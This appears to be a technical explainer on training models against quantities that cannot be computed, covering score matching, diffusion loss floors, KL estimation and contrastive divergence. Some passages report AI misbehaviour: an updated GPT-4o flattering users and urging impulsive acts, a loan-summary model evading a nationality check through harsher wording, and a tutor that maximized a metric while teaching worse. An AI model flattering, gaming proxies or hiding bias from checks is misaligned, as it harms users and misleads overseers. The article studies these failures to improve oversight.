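# Training AI on quantities that cannot be measured: methods, checks and oversight gaps

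## What it means to train on a quantity nobody can compute

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until some measure of its behaviour improves. Sometimes trainers can calculate that measure directly. If a program is meant to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, they can count its mistakes on photographs whose answers are known. In much of the field, no such calculation is available. Nobody can work out the exact probability that certain image models assign to a picture, how far a fitted model lies from the process that produced its data, or whether a chatbot's answer was honest. Trainers instead use another quantity that a computer can evaluate, and they must judge from indirect evidence whether the one they cared about improved.

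### Target, training signal and monitor

The *target* is the quantity or property that training is meant to improve or keep within a limit. The *training signal* is the computable quantity that changes the model, either through its gradient or as a reward. A *monitor* is any measurement people use to judge whether they have reached the target, whether or not it also drives training. A single logged number often serves as both signal and monitor, which makes it easy to mistake for the target.

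OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an episode in spring 2025 in which the target, the training signal and the monitors all diverged. The company was updating GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The target was, roughly, a helpful assistant that follows the company's published guidelines. The training signal was a weighted mix of rewards, to which the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The monitors were test sets run before release, a trial with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with expert testers.

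The test sets generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and finished the rollout on April 25. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In the company's early assessment, the click-based reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

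The trial probably did measure what its users liked, so we needn't assume that any monitor malfunctioned. But thumbs-up clicks were both one of the trial's metrics and part of the new training signal, which made the trial poorly suited to catching a fault that came from pleasing people too much. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it came from a different source.

### The basic vocabulary

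A *loss* is a number computed from a model's output, with lower values meaning better. Its *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter rises. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, explains that large models rarely use more refined methods because computing second-order information about the loss takes too much computation with tens of billions of parameters. The note adds that with millions or billions of examples, even the full gradient takes too much computation. Trainers therefore compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples and accept the noise.

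This procedure needs a loss with a useful slope. The count of mistakes has none, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves every classification unchanged. Trainers minimize a smoother loss instead, so the training signal differs from the target even in the textbook case. The lecture note adds that a second function, similar but not identical to the training loss, defines the desirable solution, and that the practical approach is to save many versions of the model and use that function to choose among them. In ordinary classification, the trainer can at least estimate the second function on examples held back from training.

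Much of the rest of the vocabulary comes from probability. A *density* plays the part of a probability for continuous data such as sound pressure, giving probability per unit of volume. An *expectation*, written E, is an average in which each value counts in proportion to its probability. The *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigns to observed data; the higher it is, the less the data surprise the model. The *KL divergence* from a distribution p to a distribution q is

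$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also asymmetric. For example, if p is a fair coin and q is a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, then KL(p‖q) is 0.511 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and KL(q‖p) is 0.368 nats.

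An *estimator* is a formula for approximating a quantity from samples. It is *unbiased* if it is right on average and *biased* otherwise. Suppose someone tosses the fair coin once and records log p/q for the result. Heads gives −0.588 and tails gives 1.609. These average to 0.511, the true KL divergence, so the estimator is unbiased. But neither value is close to 0.511, and the heads value is negative, which a KL divergence can never be.

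The last two terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the *reward* is the score. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, the actions are the pieces of text it writes, and the reward might be a grade for the finished answer. The target is usually the expected total reward. Common training code contains a quantity called a "loss" whose gradient at the current parameters gives the right direction for updating them, but whose value does not measure performance. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a set of worked code examples, warns that this loss can fall to minus infinity while performance collapses.

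### Why a target can be out of reach

One obstacle is a sum with too many terms. An *energy-based model* assigns each possible data point x a single number, its energy E(x), with low energy for plausible points. To turn energies into probabilities, one computes

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{-E(x')},$$

where the sum runs over every possible data point and becomes an integral for continuous data. Z is the *normalizing constant*, or partition function. As Thickstun, in *Energy Based Models*, remarks, constructing an energy function is easy, and the hard part is making the probabilities add up to one.

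With three possible data points and energies 0, 1 and 2, the sum Z is 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 1.503, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a standard set of handwritten digits, Z has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, about 10²³⁶, because each of the 784 pixels is on or off. A machine that added a billion billion terms a second would need about 10²¹⁸ seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Computing Z at this size is feasible only if the energy function has a structure that lets the sum be split into small pieces.

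*Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections* (2015) used real models of this size on those same digits. They were restricted Boltzmann machines, energy-based models with a layer of visible units for the pixels and a layer of hidden units. Their structure allows the sum to be taken over the hidden units alone, but 100 hidden units still leave 2¹⁰⁰ terms. *Solving Classical and Quantum Spin Glasses with Deep Boltzmann Quantum States* (2026) reports that the partition function of Boltzmann machines is provably intractable, but that this is often tolerable because many uses need only averages over samples from the model. Approximations of Z itself can differ widely. For one machine with 100 hidden units, the 2015 experiments gave a lower bound on log Z of 348 by an older method and 433 by a newer one, a difference that corresponds to a factor of about 10³⁷ in Z.

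Training cannot ignore Z and only lower the energy of the observed data, because the log-likelihood also depends on the energies of the other points. In the three-point example, suppose the first point is the observed one and training lowers its energy from 0 to −1. If the other energies stay at 1 and 2, its probability rises from 0.665 to 0.844. If they also fall by 1, its probability does not change. If they fall by 2, the probability drops to 0.422.

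Without Z, we can still compare the probabilities of points within one model. The first point is e times as probable as the second whatever Z is, because Z cancels from the ratio. Z also drops out of the slope of the log-density with respect to the data, and *Score Matching* (Miranda, 2026) explains how a training method can rely on that fact alone. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes another method, which uses samples from the model to estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood, even though the log-likelihood itself cannot be computed. The estimate is unbiased if the samples are exact and biased if the sampling stops early. Other models, such as variational autoencoders, have a different intractable sum or integral and train on a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the ELBO. Autoregressive models, the family that includes most chatbots, avoid the problem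 because they produce data one piece at a time, and the probabilities of the options for each piece add up to one by construction.

Even when a model's likelihood can be computed exactly, the data distribution remains unknown. Someone training an image model has a finite set of photographs, but not the probability distribution they came from. The same problem arises in physics simulation. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), which covers generative models for fluid flow, lists having only a finite number of realizations as a major obstacle, alongside the partition function.

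 That does not prevent training. For a fixed data distribution, as Song and Kingma show, the average negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log q(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,q)+H(p_{\mathrm{data}}).$$

The last term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model, so lowering the left side lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the coin example, the left side is 1.204, the sum of a divergence of 0.511 and an entropy of 0.693. For photographs or speech, nobody knows the entropy, so a fall in the left side shows how much the divergence has fallen but not how much remains. In practice, the left side is also estimated by averaging over a finite set of examples, which adds sampling error.

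A third difficulty is that a quantity can have too many terms to add up, even when each term is easy to compute. Trainers who adapt a language model with reinforcement learning commonly limit its KL divergence from the original model, partly to keep it fluent. Both models give an exact probability for any text, but the divergence is an average over every possible text, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that there are infinitely many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts that are 20 tokens long.

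Practitioners therefore estimate the value from samples. The plain estimator draws texts from one model and averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, as in the coin toss. It has the same defects on a larger scale, since it is unbiased but noisy and can come out negative. Amini and colleagues constructed another unbiased estimator whose variance is never larger than the plain one's. Their estimator gave steadier results when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. The exact value still could not be computed, but in this case, at least, more samples bring the estimate closer to it.

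More sampling does not help when the target is a property without a label, such as honesty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind consider strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the researchers argue that the field lacks such examples.

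Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while an automatic check penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the check did not catch. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex for harsher wording without any such plan. The summaries look the same either way, but the right label depends on what the model believed and intended. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see how the behaviour changes. They also discuss easier substitutes, such as detecting statements that the model believes to be false, which they expect to help but not to be sufficient. Until someone settles what the label should be, nobody can compute an error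 rate for the model or the detector.

### Six relations between signal and target

How the training signal relates to the target determines what a trainer can conclude when the signal improves. The signal may differ from the target only by an unknown constant, as the negative log-likelihood does from the KL divergence, or it may be a bound on the target, with a *gap* between them. Sometimes the target property comes from the training procedure and appears nowhere in the loss, and sometimes a proof about the procedure establishes limits on what can go wrong.

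The weakest substitute for the target is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that correlates with the target but is neither equal to it nor a proven bound on it. Proxies are hard to avoid. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from aims such as minimizing a passenger's discomfort, which no sensor measures directly, and replaces them with measurable outcomes. A usable sign that such a replacement has failed, given in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), is that the proxy rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. This sign can miss failures in which a model exploits the proxy from the start or raises it while quality stays flat.

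A proxy can be unsafe to optimize even if it was a good measure beforehand. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a correction to an AI tutor raised a metric of adaptive teaching at every decision point, but trained educators rated the corrected teaching lower in every category. The metric scored each activity separately and averaged the scores, so a tutor could maximize it by repeating the best-scoring activity for ever. The metric would have done well on a standard checklist for the validity of measures.

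| Relation of signal to target | What an improving number shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to an unknown constant | The target improved by the same amount, apart from sampling error | How far the target still is from its best value |
| One-sided bound | The guaranteed level of the target is better than before | That the target itself improved; the gap may have narrowed instead |
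| Estimated gradient with no matching value | Nothing reliable about the target | Whether the updates are working, which takes a separate measurement |
| Side effect of the optimizer | The explicit loss fell | That the hoped-for property appeared, since the loss has no term for it |
| Guarantee by proof | The proven limit is tighter, if the assumptions hold and the code matches the proof | How the system behaves within the limit, or that the assumptions hold |
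| Correlated stand-in | The stand-in improved | That the target improved; further optimization can drive the two apart |

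## Fitting a density through its gradient

Score matching relies on the fact that the normalizing constant Z drops out of the slope of an energy-based model's log-density. Since log q(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the slope is

$$\psi_q(x)=\nabla_x\log q(x)=-\nabla_x E(x).$$

This gradient is the *score*. It has one entry for each coordinate of the data point and points in the direction where the log-density rises fastest. A program can compute it from the energy alone. Statisticians often use "score" for a different quantity, the gradient with respect to the parameters.

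### Score matching

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed fitting a model by bringing its score as close as possible to the score of the data. The target is the *Fisher divergence*,

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\|\psi_\theta(x)-\psi_p(x)\|^2,$$

where p is the data distribution and θ stands for the model's parameters. Matching slopes may look too weak to pin down a distribution, since two curves can run parallel at different heights. But if two log-densities have the same slope everywhere, they differ by a constant, and as Miranda explains, that constant must be zero because both densities have to total one.

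The obstacle is ψ_p, since the trainer has only samples from the data distribution. Hyvärinen's contribution was to show that the unknown score drops out. In one dimension, expanding the square gives

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[\psi_p^2]-\mathbb{E}_p[\psi_p\,\psi_\theta]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[\psi_\theta^2].$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and the last is an average over the data of something computable. Only the middle term is a problem. Since ψ_p is the derivative of log p, it equals p′/p, so the density cancels and integration by parts moves the derivative onto the model:

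$$-\int p\,\psi_p\,\psi_\theta\,dx=-\int p'\,\psi_\theta\,dx=-\big[p\,\psi_\theta\big]_{-\infty}^{\infty}+\int p\,\psi_\theta'\,dx.$$

If p·ψ_θ shrinks to zero at both ends, the bracket vanishes. What is left is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\psi_\theta'(x)+\tfrac12\psi_\theta(x)^2\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The trainer computes everything inside the average from the model and estimates the average from training examples. With many coordinates, ψ_θ′ becomes the sum of the derivatives of each score entry with respect to its own coordinate. The squared term is smallest when the log-density is flat at the data points, so a completely flat model would minimize it. The derivative term prevents that outcome because it is most negative when the data points sit on sharp peaks. Together, the two terms serve the same purpose as Z in the likelihood.

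The derivation requires that the data density be differentiable, that the scores have finite mean squares, and that the boundary term from integration by parts vanish. Waiting times can violate the last condition, because they are never negative and their density may jump at zero. The method does not apply to text, because tokens are discrete and there is no gradient to take with respect to them. Masked diffusion language models therefore hide tokens instead of changing them slightly.

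A small case shows what the logged number means. Let the model be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², and let the data have mean zero and variance v. The model's score is −x/s², the derivative of that is −1/s², and the average of x² is v, so the computable loss is

$$\frac{v}{2s^4}-\frac{1}{s^2}.$$

The computable loss is lowest at s² = v, where it equals −1/(2v). If the data are Gaussian, the true Fisher divergence is (v/2)(1/s² − 1/v)², which equals the computable loss plus 1/(2v). This divergence is zero at s² = v. With v = 2, a perfect fit therefore appears in the log as −0.25. Doubling every data value raises v to 8, and a perfect fit then appears as −0.0625, so the logged loss can't be used to judge the fit without the constant 1/(2v).

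Now suppose each data point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The data are no longer Gaussian, but their total variance is again 2. This model's loss depends on the data only through v, so the whole training curve is the same as before, including the final value of −0.25. But the distribution has a flatter top than any Gaussian, and the true divergence at the minimum is about 0.025. Nobody could tell from the log that this fit is imperfect and the earlier one was perfect.

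The score matching estimate converges on the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the model family contains the true distribution and the optimizer finds the global minimum. Contrastive divergence, a sampling shortcut, generally stays biased even under these conditions. Hyvärinen tested score matching on a four-dimensional model whose Z is known, so that he could compare the method with maximum likelihood. Its errors shrank as the samples grew from 500 to 16,000 points and were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood. When the data came from a slightly different distribution than the model assumed, score matching did slightly better.

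The derivative term takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Song, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Score Matching*, count about D + 1 gradient computations per example for data with D coordinates, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates. They instead compare the two scores only along a random direction, which takes two gradient computations and gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of a similar objective. They found that one direction per example was usually enough.

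### Learning the score by removing noise

Pascal Vincent found another way round the second derivatives in 2011, and it is the one on which diffusion models rely. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to each data point, y = x + σε, and trains the network to predict the noise. Given x, the log-density of y has the slope −ε/σ, which the trainer knows, having drawn ε. The *denoising score matching* loss is therefore

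$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\psi_\theta(y)+\varepsilon/\sigma\|^2.$$

The network sees only y, and many combinations of x and ε could have produced it. Under a squared loss the best prediction is the average of −ε/σ over all those combinations, weighted by how probable each is given y. That average is the score of the noisy data. To see why, write the noisy density as p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) p(y|x) dx, differentiate with respect to y and divide by p_σ(y):

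$$\psi_\sigma(y)=\int p(x\,|\,y)\,\nabla_y\log p(y\,|\,x)\,dx.$$

The loss then splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\psi_\theta(y)-\psi_\sigma(y)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|{-\varepsilon/\sigma}-\psi_\sigma(y)\|^2.$$

The first is twice the Fisher divergence between the noisy data and the model. The second measures how much the noise varies once y is fixed, and it does not depend on θ. So the trainer again optimizes the target plus an unknown constant, although the target has changed slightly, from the score of the clean data to the score of the noisy data. A network that has learned this score can also denoise, because the best guess at the clean x is y + σ²ψ_σ(y).

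A diffusion model is one network trained in this way at many noise levels. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, write the noisy point as

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon,$$

which runs from clean data at t = 0 to something close to pure noise at the end. To generate an image, a program starts from random noise and moves back through the levels in small steps, using the learned score at each one. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, this produces the data distribution. The trainer chooses how often the network practises each noise level and how heavily each level counts in the total, and these two choices make up the *training schedule*.

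In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which a point should travel between noise and data. On the straight path x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, the velocity is ε − x₀. The network is again given only x_t, so its best prediction is the average velocity of all the noise-data pairs whose paths pass through that point. Xu and colleagues show that at each noise level the flow-matching loss is the denoising loss times a known factor, so both losses are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

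### Reading a loss whose best value is unknown

Take the coin again. The clean value is +1 or −1, the noise has variance one, and the network must guess the clean value from the noisy one. If it sees y = 0.5, the clean value was +1 with probability 0.73 and −1 with probability 0.27, and the best guess is the average, 0.46. In general the best guess is tanh(y). It is always somewhat wrong, because the noise has destroyed information. The formula that Xu and colleagues give for the lowest possible loss is

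$$\mathbb{E}\|x_0\|^2-\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[x_0\,|\,x_t]\big\|^2,$$

the average squared size of the clean data minus that of the best guess. Here it comes to 1 − 0.55, or about 0.45.

A perfect denoiser therefore has a squared error of 0.45, while one that always answers zero has an error of 1. A third denoiser, which halves its input, has an error of 0.50. Halving would be optimal if the clean data were Gaussian with variance one, and it corresponds to the Gaussian model that could not be distinguished from a perfect fit in the earlier example. Someone who knows that the minimum error is 0.45 can tell that this denoiser is imperfect, but only by 0.05. Without that minimum, they might compare 0.50 with zero and think the network had much left to learn.

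The floor depends on what the network predicts. On the same task, a flow-matching network halfway along its path has a floor of about 1.80, four times as high, for a model of the same quality. The floor also depends on the noise level. For clean-data prediction, it is near zero when there is little noise and approaches the variance of the data when there is a lot. Shifting training towards lower noise levels will therefore usually reduce the average loss, even if the network has not changed.

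Nobody can work out the floor for a real data set by hand, but one can estimate it without training a model. Computing the first term in the formula takes one pass over the data. For the second, Xu and colleagues make many noisy images and compute the best clean guess for each as a weighted average of all the training images, with more weight on those closer to the noisy image. The computation grows with the square of the size of the data set, so for large data sets they average over a random subset.

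Estimates from random subsets vary widely when the noise is weak, because nearly all the weight belongs to the image from which the noisy one was made, and a subset will usually miss it. Forcing this source image into every subset makes it appear far more often than it should. Denoising then looks easier than it is and the estimated floor comes out too low, which would make a good model look underfitted. Xu and colleagues keep the source image in every subset but divide its weight by a constant C, and suggest setting C to about four times the ratio of data set size to subset size. On CIFAR-10 and FFHQ-64, two image collections small enough for the full calculation, the corrected estimate stayed very close to the full one. At a difficult intermediate noise level on CIFAR-10, the errors were large both with no correction and with an infinite C.

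Subtracting the floor showed where several well-known models fell short. On CIFAR-10, most of the excess loss was at intermediate noise levels, and models that predict the noise also did badly at the highest levels. Near the noise level where the floor first rises above zero, models with more excess loss produced better images. Less excess loss went with better images only at noise levels below that. This pattern comes from four training set-ups, so it is suggestive at most, but it counts against using even the corrected loss, averaged over all noise levels, as a measure of image quality.

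Xu and colleagues built a training schedule on these findings. It weights each noise level by roughly the inverse of its floor, adds weight at the low levels where excess loss seemed to do harm, and trains more often on levels with more weighted excess. They judged the results by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On ImageNet-64, the schedule lowered the FID of EDM, an established diffusion model, from 2.44 to 2.25, and that of a flow-matching model from 3.06 to 2.29 with the same sampler. On CIFAR-10, the gain for class-conditional EDM was small, from 1.79 to 1.75. On ImageNet-256, LightningDiT's FID fell from 2.29 to 2.08, about 9%. The starting figure is the researchers' own reproduction, and the gain is about 4% against the originally published 2.17.

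The floor also matters when extrapolating from small models to large ones. A scaling law is usually a power law, in which each doubling of computation multiplies the loss by the same factor, giving a straight line on logarithmic axes. If part of the loss can never go away, the line bends. Suppose the floor is 0.45 and successive models reach 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55. The excess over the floor halves each time, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10, but the raw losses seem to be levelling off.

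Xu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-64 with models of 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At one high noise level, subtracting the floor raised the correlation between the log-transformed points and a straight line from 0.82 to 0.94. The correlation for the total loss, corrected in the same way, was 0.9917. The improvement is in the expected direction, but correlation is a lenient test for a smooth, steadily falling curve. The fitted law for the total loss is 0.3675·F^(−0.014) + 0.015, where F is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation removes only about 3% of the loss above the 0.015 floor.

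Xu and colleagues warn that a model whose loss reaches the floor on its training set has overfitted. They calculate the floor from the ideal denoiser for that finite set, which returns weighted averages of the training images, and a program that generates with it ends up reproducing them. A denoiser for all the photographs that might have been in the set has more candidates to distinguish, so its floor is higher on average. A model that generalizes should therefore have some excess loss on its training data, but nobody knows how much. Xu and colleagues propose judging generalization by comparing the loss on held-out images with the optimal value. A training loss that keeps approaching the floor while the held-out loss rises is a sign of memorization.

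### Two different mixtures with nearly the same score

The target itself has a weakness even when its floor is known. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) considers two mixtures of the same pair of Gaussians, centred at −5 and +5 with variance one. The first mixture puts 20% of its weight on the Gaussian at −5 and 80% on the one at +5, and the second reverses these proportions. The two mixtures are very different for almost any purpose, and the KL divergence between them is 0.6 × log 4, or about 0.83 nats.

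Their scores, however, are almost the same where nearly all the data lie. Near +5 the other component contributes almost nothing, so the log-density is that of a single Gaussian plus the logarithm of its share. That logarithm is a constant, so it has no effect on the slope. The shares affect the score only around x = 0, where the two components meet. The scores differ by 6 at zero, but only about three in a million data points would fall within half a unit of it. Averaged over the data, the Fisher divergence is about 0.00001. A trainer could fit the second model to data from the first and see a loss that is optimal to four decimal places.

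Researchers call this *blindness* to the mixture weights. With Gaussians the problem is in principle only numerical, because the divergence is slightly above zero and unlimited data would reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that the blindness becomes exact if the data lie in separate regions with no density between them. Equal slopes normally imply equal distributions because matching the slopes leaves only one unknown constant, and requiring the density to total one fixes it. With two separate regions there are two unknown constants but still only one requirement, so any split of the mass between the regions gives a Fisher divergence of zero.

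They also propose repairing this by mixing the data with samples from a broad distribution that connects the separated regions, fitting the combined density, and then subtracting the broad distribution. On a mixture of four well-separated Gaussians with unequal shares, this cut the KL divergence of the fitted model from 3.52 to 0.17. The subtraction requires an estimate of the normalizing constant Z, but only once, after training.

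### How noise brings the proportions back

Diffusion models seem to learn the shares of a mixture better than this would suggest, and Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. Adding noise leaves the shares unchanged but makes the components overlap. In the usual formulation, the data shrink as the noise grows, so the components at ±5 move towards zero while each keeps a variance of one. When they reach ±1, they overlap heavily, the region where the scores differ contains much of the data, and the Fisher divergence between the two mixtures is about 0.27 instead of 0.00001. A network trained at that noise level therefore gets a strong signal about the shares.

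An identity in Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, accounts for the whole 0.83 nats. Let a be the fraction of the signal's variance that survives at a given noise level, falling from 1 to some final value a_T, and let J(a) be the Fisher divergence at that level. Then

$$\int_{a_T}^{1}\frac{J(a)}{a}\,da=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,q_T),$$

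where the subscripts 0 and T mark the clean and the noisiest versions of the data and the model. If the final level is almost pure noise, the last term is almost zero, and the score errors, added up over all noise levels with this weighting, equal the KL divergence. Luo and Hashemi study a regression model with two components, of which the mixture at ±5 is a special case. Working out the integral for that mixture shows that less than 1% of the 0.83 nats comes from levels at which the components are still more than three standard deviations from zero. Nearly all the information about the shares comes from the noisier levels, which a trainer concerned with fine detail might be tempted to neglect.

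Adding noise to a sample never makes it more informative about the shares, but it does change what the score describes. At low noise the score describes the shape of each component separately, while at higher noise it also depends on the components' relative size. Dennehy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an estimator with access to a slightly corrupted score at the higher noise level has a smaller worst-case error than any estimator with access only to the score of the clean data.

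To put a number on the effect they define the *diffusion score sensitivity index*. Let γ* be the true share of one component and γ any other value. The index is

$$L(\gamma^*)=\inf_{\gamma}\frac{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2},$$

where ℓ is the squared difference between the two mixtures' scores, averaged over the data and over all the noise levels in the schedule, with more weight on the noisier ones. If the learned scores correspond to a mixture with share γ, and their averaged error is ℓ, then the squared error in the share is at most ℓ/L. A large index means that a small score error guarantees nearly correct proportions. With a small index there is no such assurance.

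Dennehy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the index for two spherical Gaussians of equal width and a linear noise schedule. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. With the centres nine units apart, they put the index at 0.37 or more for every true share, so the squared error in the share is at most about 2.7 times the score error. (One of their figure captions gives 0.27, which would make the factor 3.7.) If the index is at least 0.37, an averaged score error of 0.001 limits the error in the share to about five percentage points, and guaranteeing an error within one percentage point requires a score error below 0.00004.

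With numbers this small, the floor is a problem again. The logged denoising loss is never less than the score error, so formally it also limits the error in the share. But the logged loss includes the floor, and dividing a floor of even 0.45 by 0.37 gives a limit above one, which is useless because a share cannot be wrong by more than one. The guarantee is useful in practice only to someone who can subtract the floor to within a few hundred-thousandths. Xu and colleagues estimate the floor to diagnose underfitting, and nothing in their tests suggests that their estimates are that precise.

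In their first experiment, Dennehy and colleagues used the exact score instead of a learned one. They generated samples from a ten-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a true share of 0.6, using 100 sampling steps, and changed the noise schedule to lower the index. As the index fell, the shares among the generated samples became more biased and more variable, while the centres and spreads of the components stayed accurate. Since the score was exact, the error came from the coarse steps.

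The second experiment used handwritten ones and eights, compressed by a small network, with ones making up 40% of the data. Under a linear schedule, a trained diffusion model reproduced that share with a relative error of 1%, according to a classifier applied to the generated digits. Under a schedule that cut the index tenfold, the relative error was 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked about as good under both schedules.

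A schedule can lose the effect by passing too quickly through the noise levels at which the components overlap. Any continuous schedule that ends in nearly pure noise must pass through these levels, but if they take up only a small fraction of it, the index shrinks roughly in proportion, however strong the signal is there. A sampler with 100 steps may then take only a few of them where the proportions are decided. Dennehy and colleagues suggest that methods for faster sampling, which take fewer steps and choose their noise levels for speed, may be vulnerable in this way. A team that changes the sampler after training should therefore recount the categories in the output rather than rely on the training loss or the look of the samples. The index is less helpful here because calculating it requires the true share and the true scores. For the digits, the researchers had to use trained models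 in place of the true scores.

Their explanation covers sampling, where each sample passes through every noise level on the way to becoming an image, but not uses that need the energy function itself, such as comparing the stability of two shapes of a molecule. Those uses take the energy at the lowest noise level, where each island still has its own unknown constant. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, show that at a low noise level mixtures with shares from 0.2 to 0.8 have nearly identical scores. They add a second loss that trains the model to classify which of several noise levels a sample came from. Doing this well requires the right ratio between the densities at different levels, which ties the height of each island at low noise to levels where the islands have merged. The added loss is not sufficient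 alone, because multiplying the densities at every level by the same function of the data point can leave it unchanged. When it is combined with denoising score matching, the true densities are the only minimum.

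## Checking that the gradient lowers the number you log

Score matching updates the model with the gradient of the logged loss, so the loss and the target fall together. Some widely used methods lack this property. Contrastive divergence, an older way of training energy-based models, computes an update that is not the gradient of any function. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has a well-defined value, and the log may contain a good estimate of it even while the code follows the gradient of something else.

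### Contrastive divergence

For an energy-based model q with parameters θ, the exact gradient of the log-likelihood of a data point x is

$$\nabla_\theta\log q(x)=-\nabla_\theta E(x)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big].$$

Following the gradient lowers the energy of the training example and raises the energy of points to which the model currently assigns high probability. In the earlier three-point example, the slope of the observed point's log-likelihood is −0.335 with respect to its own energy, and 0.245 and 0.090 with respect to the energies of the other two points.

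The second term is an average over the model's own distribution, so estimating it takes samples. The usual tool is a Markov chain, a procedure that changes a point at random, step by step, under rules chosen so that the points eventually follow the model's distribution. "Eventually" can mean a very long time. In 2002, Geoffrey Hinton proposed starting the chain at a training example and stopping after k steps, often just one. If x̃ is the point where the chain stops, the update is

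$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\nabla_\theta E(\tilde x)-\nabla_\theta E(x).$$

When the model matches the data, the chain starts in the right distribution and stays there, so the average update is correctly zero. Otherwise, x̃ is usually too close to the data. In the extreme case, the chain never moves, so x̃ equals x and the update is zero however bad the model is.

Hinton originally justified contrastive divergence learning using the difference between two KL divergences, one from the data to the model and one from the chain's k-step distribution to the model. *Contrastive Divergence Learning Is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (Omer and Michaeli, 2020) recounts that the gradient of this difference has three terms. The third is intractable, and Hinton's derivation dropped it on the argument that it is small. The resulting update therefore follows the gradient of neither the likelihood nor that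 difference.

Contrastive divergence does not follow the gradient of any other function either. Tieleman (2007) concluded this in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, and Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) showed it for the one-step update of restricted Boltzmann machines with binary units in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*. They also constructed a regularization term that makes training cycle forever. Small enough steps down the gradient of a fixed function can't cycle, because each step lowers the function, and its value would have to rise again for the parameters to return to where they started. An update that moves the parameters (a, b) in the direction (−b, a) does circle the origin, so it can't be following the gradient of any function.

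Some special chains are exceptions. *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (2016) cites one for Boltzmann machines without hidden units. If the chain takes one step, resampling a randomly chosen unit, the average update is the gradient of a pseudo-likelihood, which is built from the probability of each unit given all the others. Omer and Michaeli cite another exception, a chain that makes very small noisy moves along the score. In the limit of tiny moves, its one-step update is the same as that of score matching. It must then share score matching's insensitivity to mixture weights, since such a chain never crosses from one separate region of data to another.

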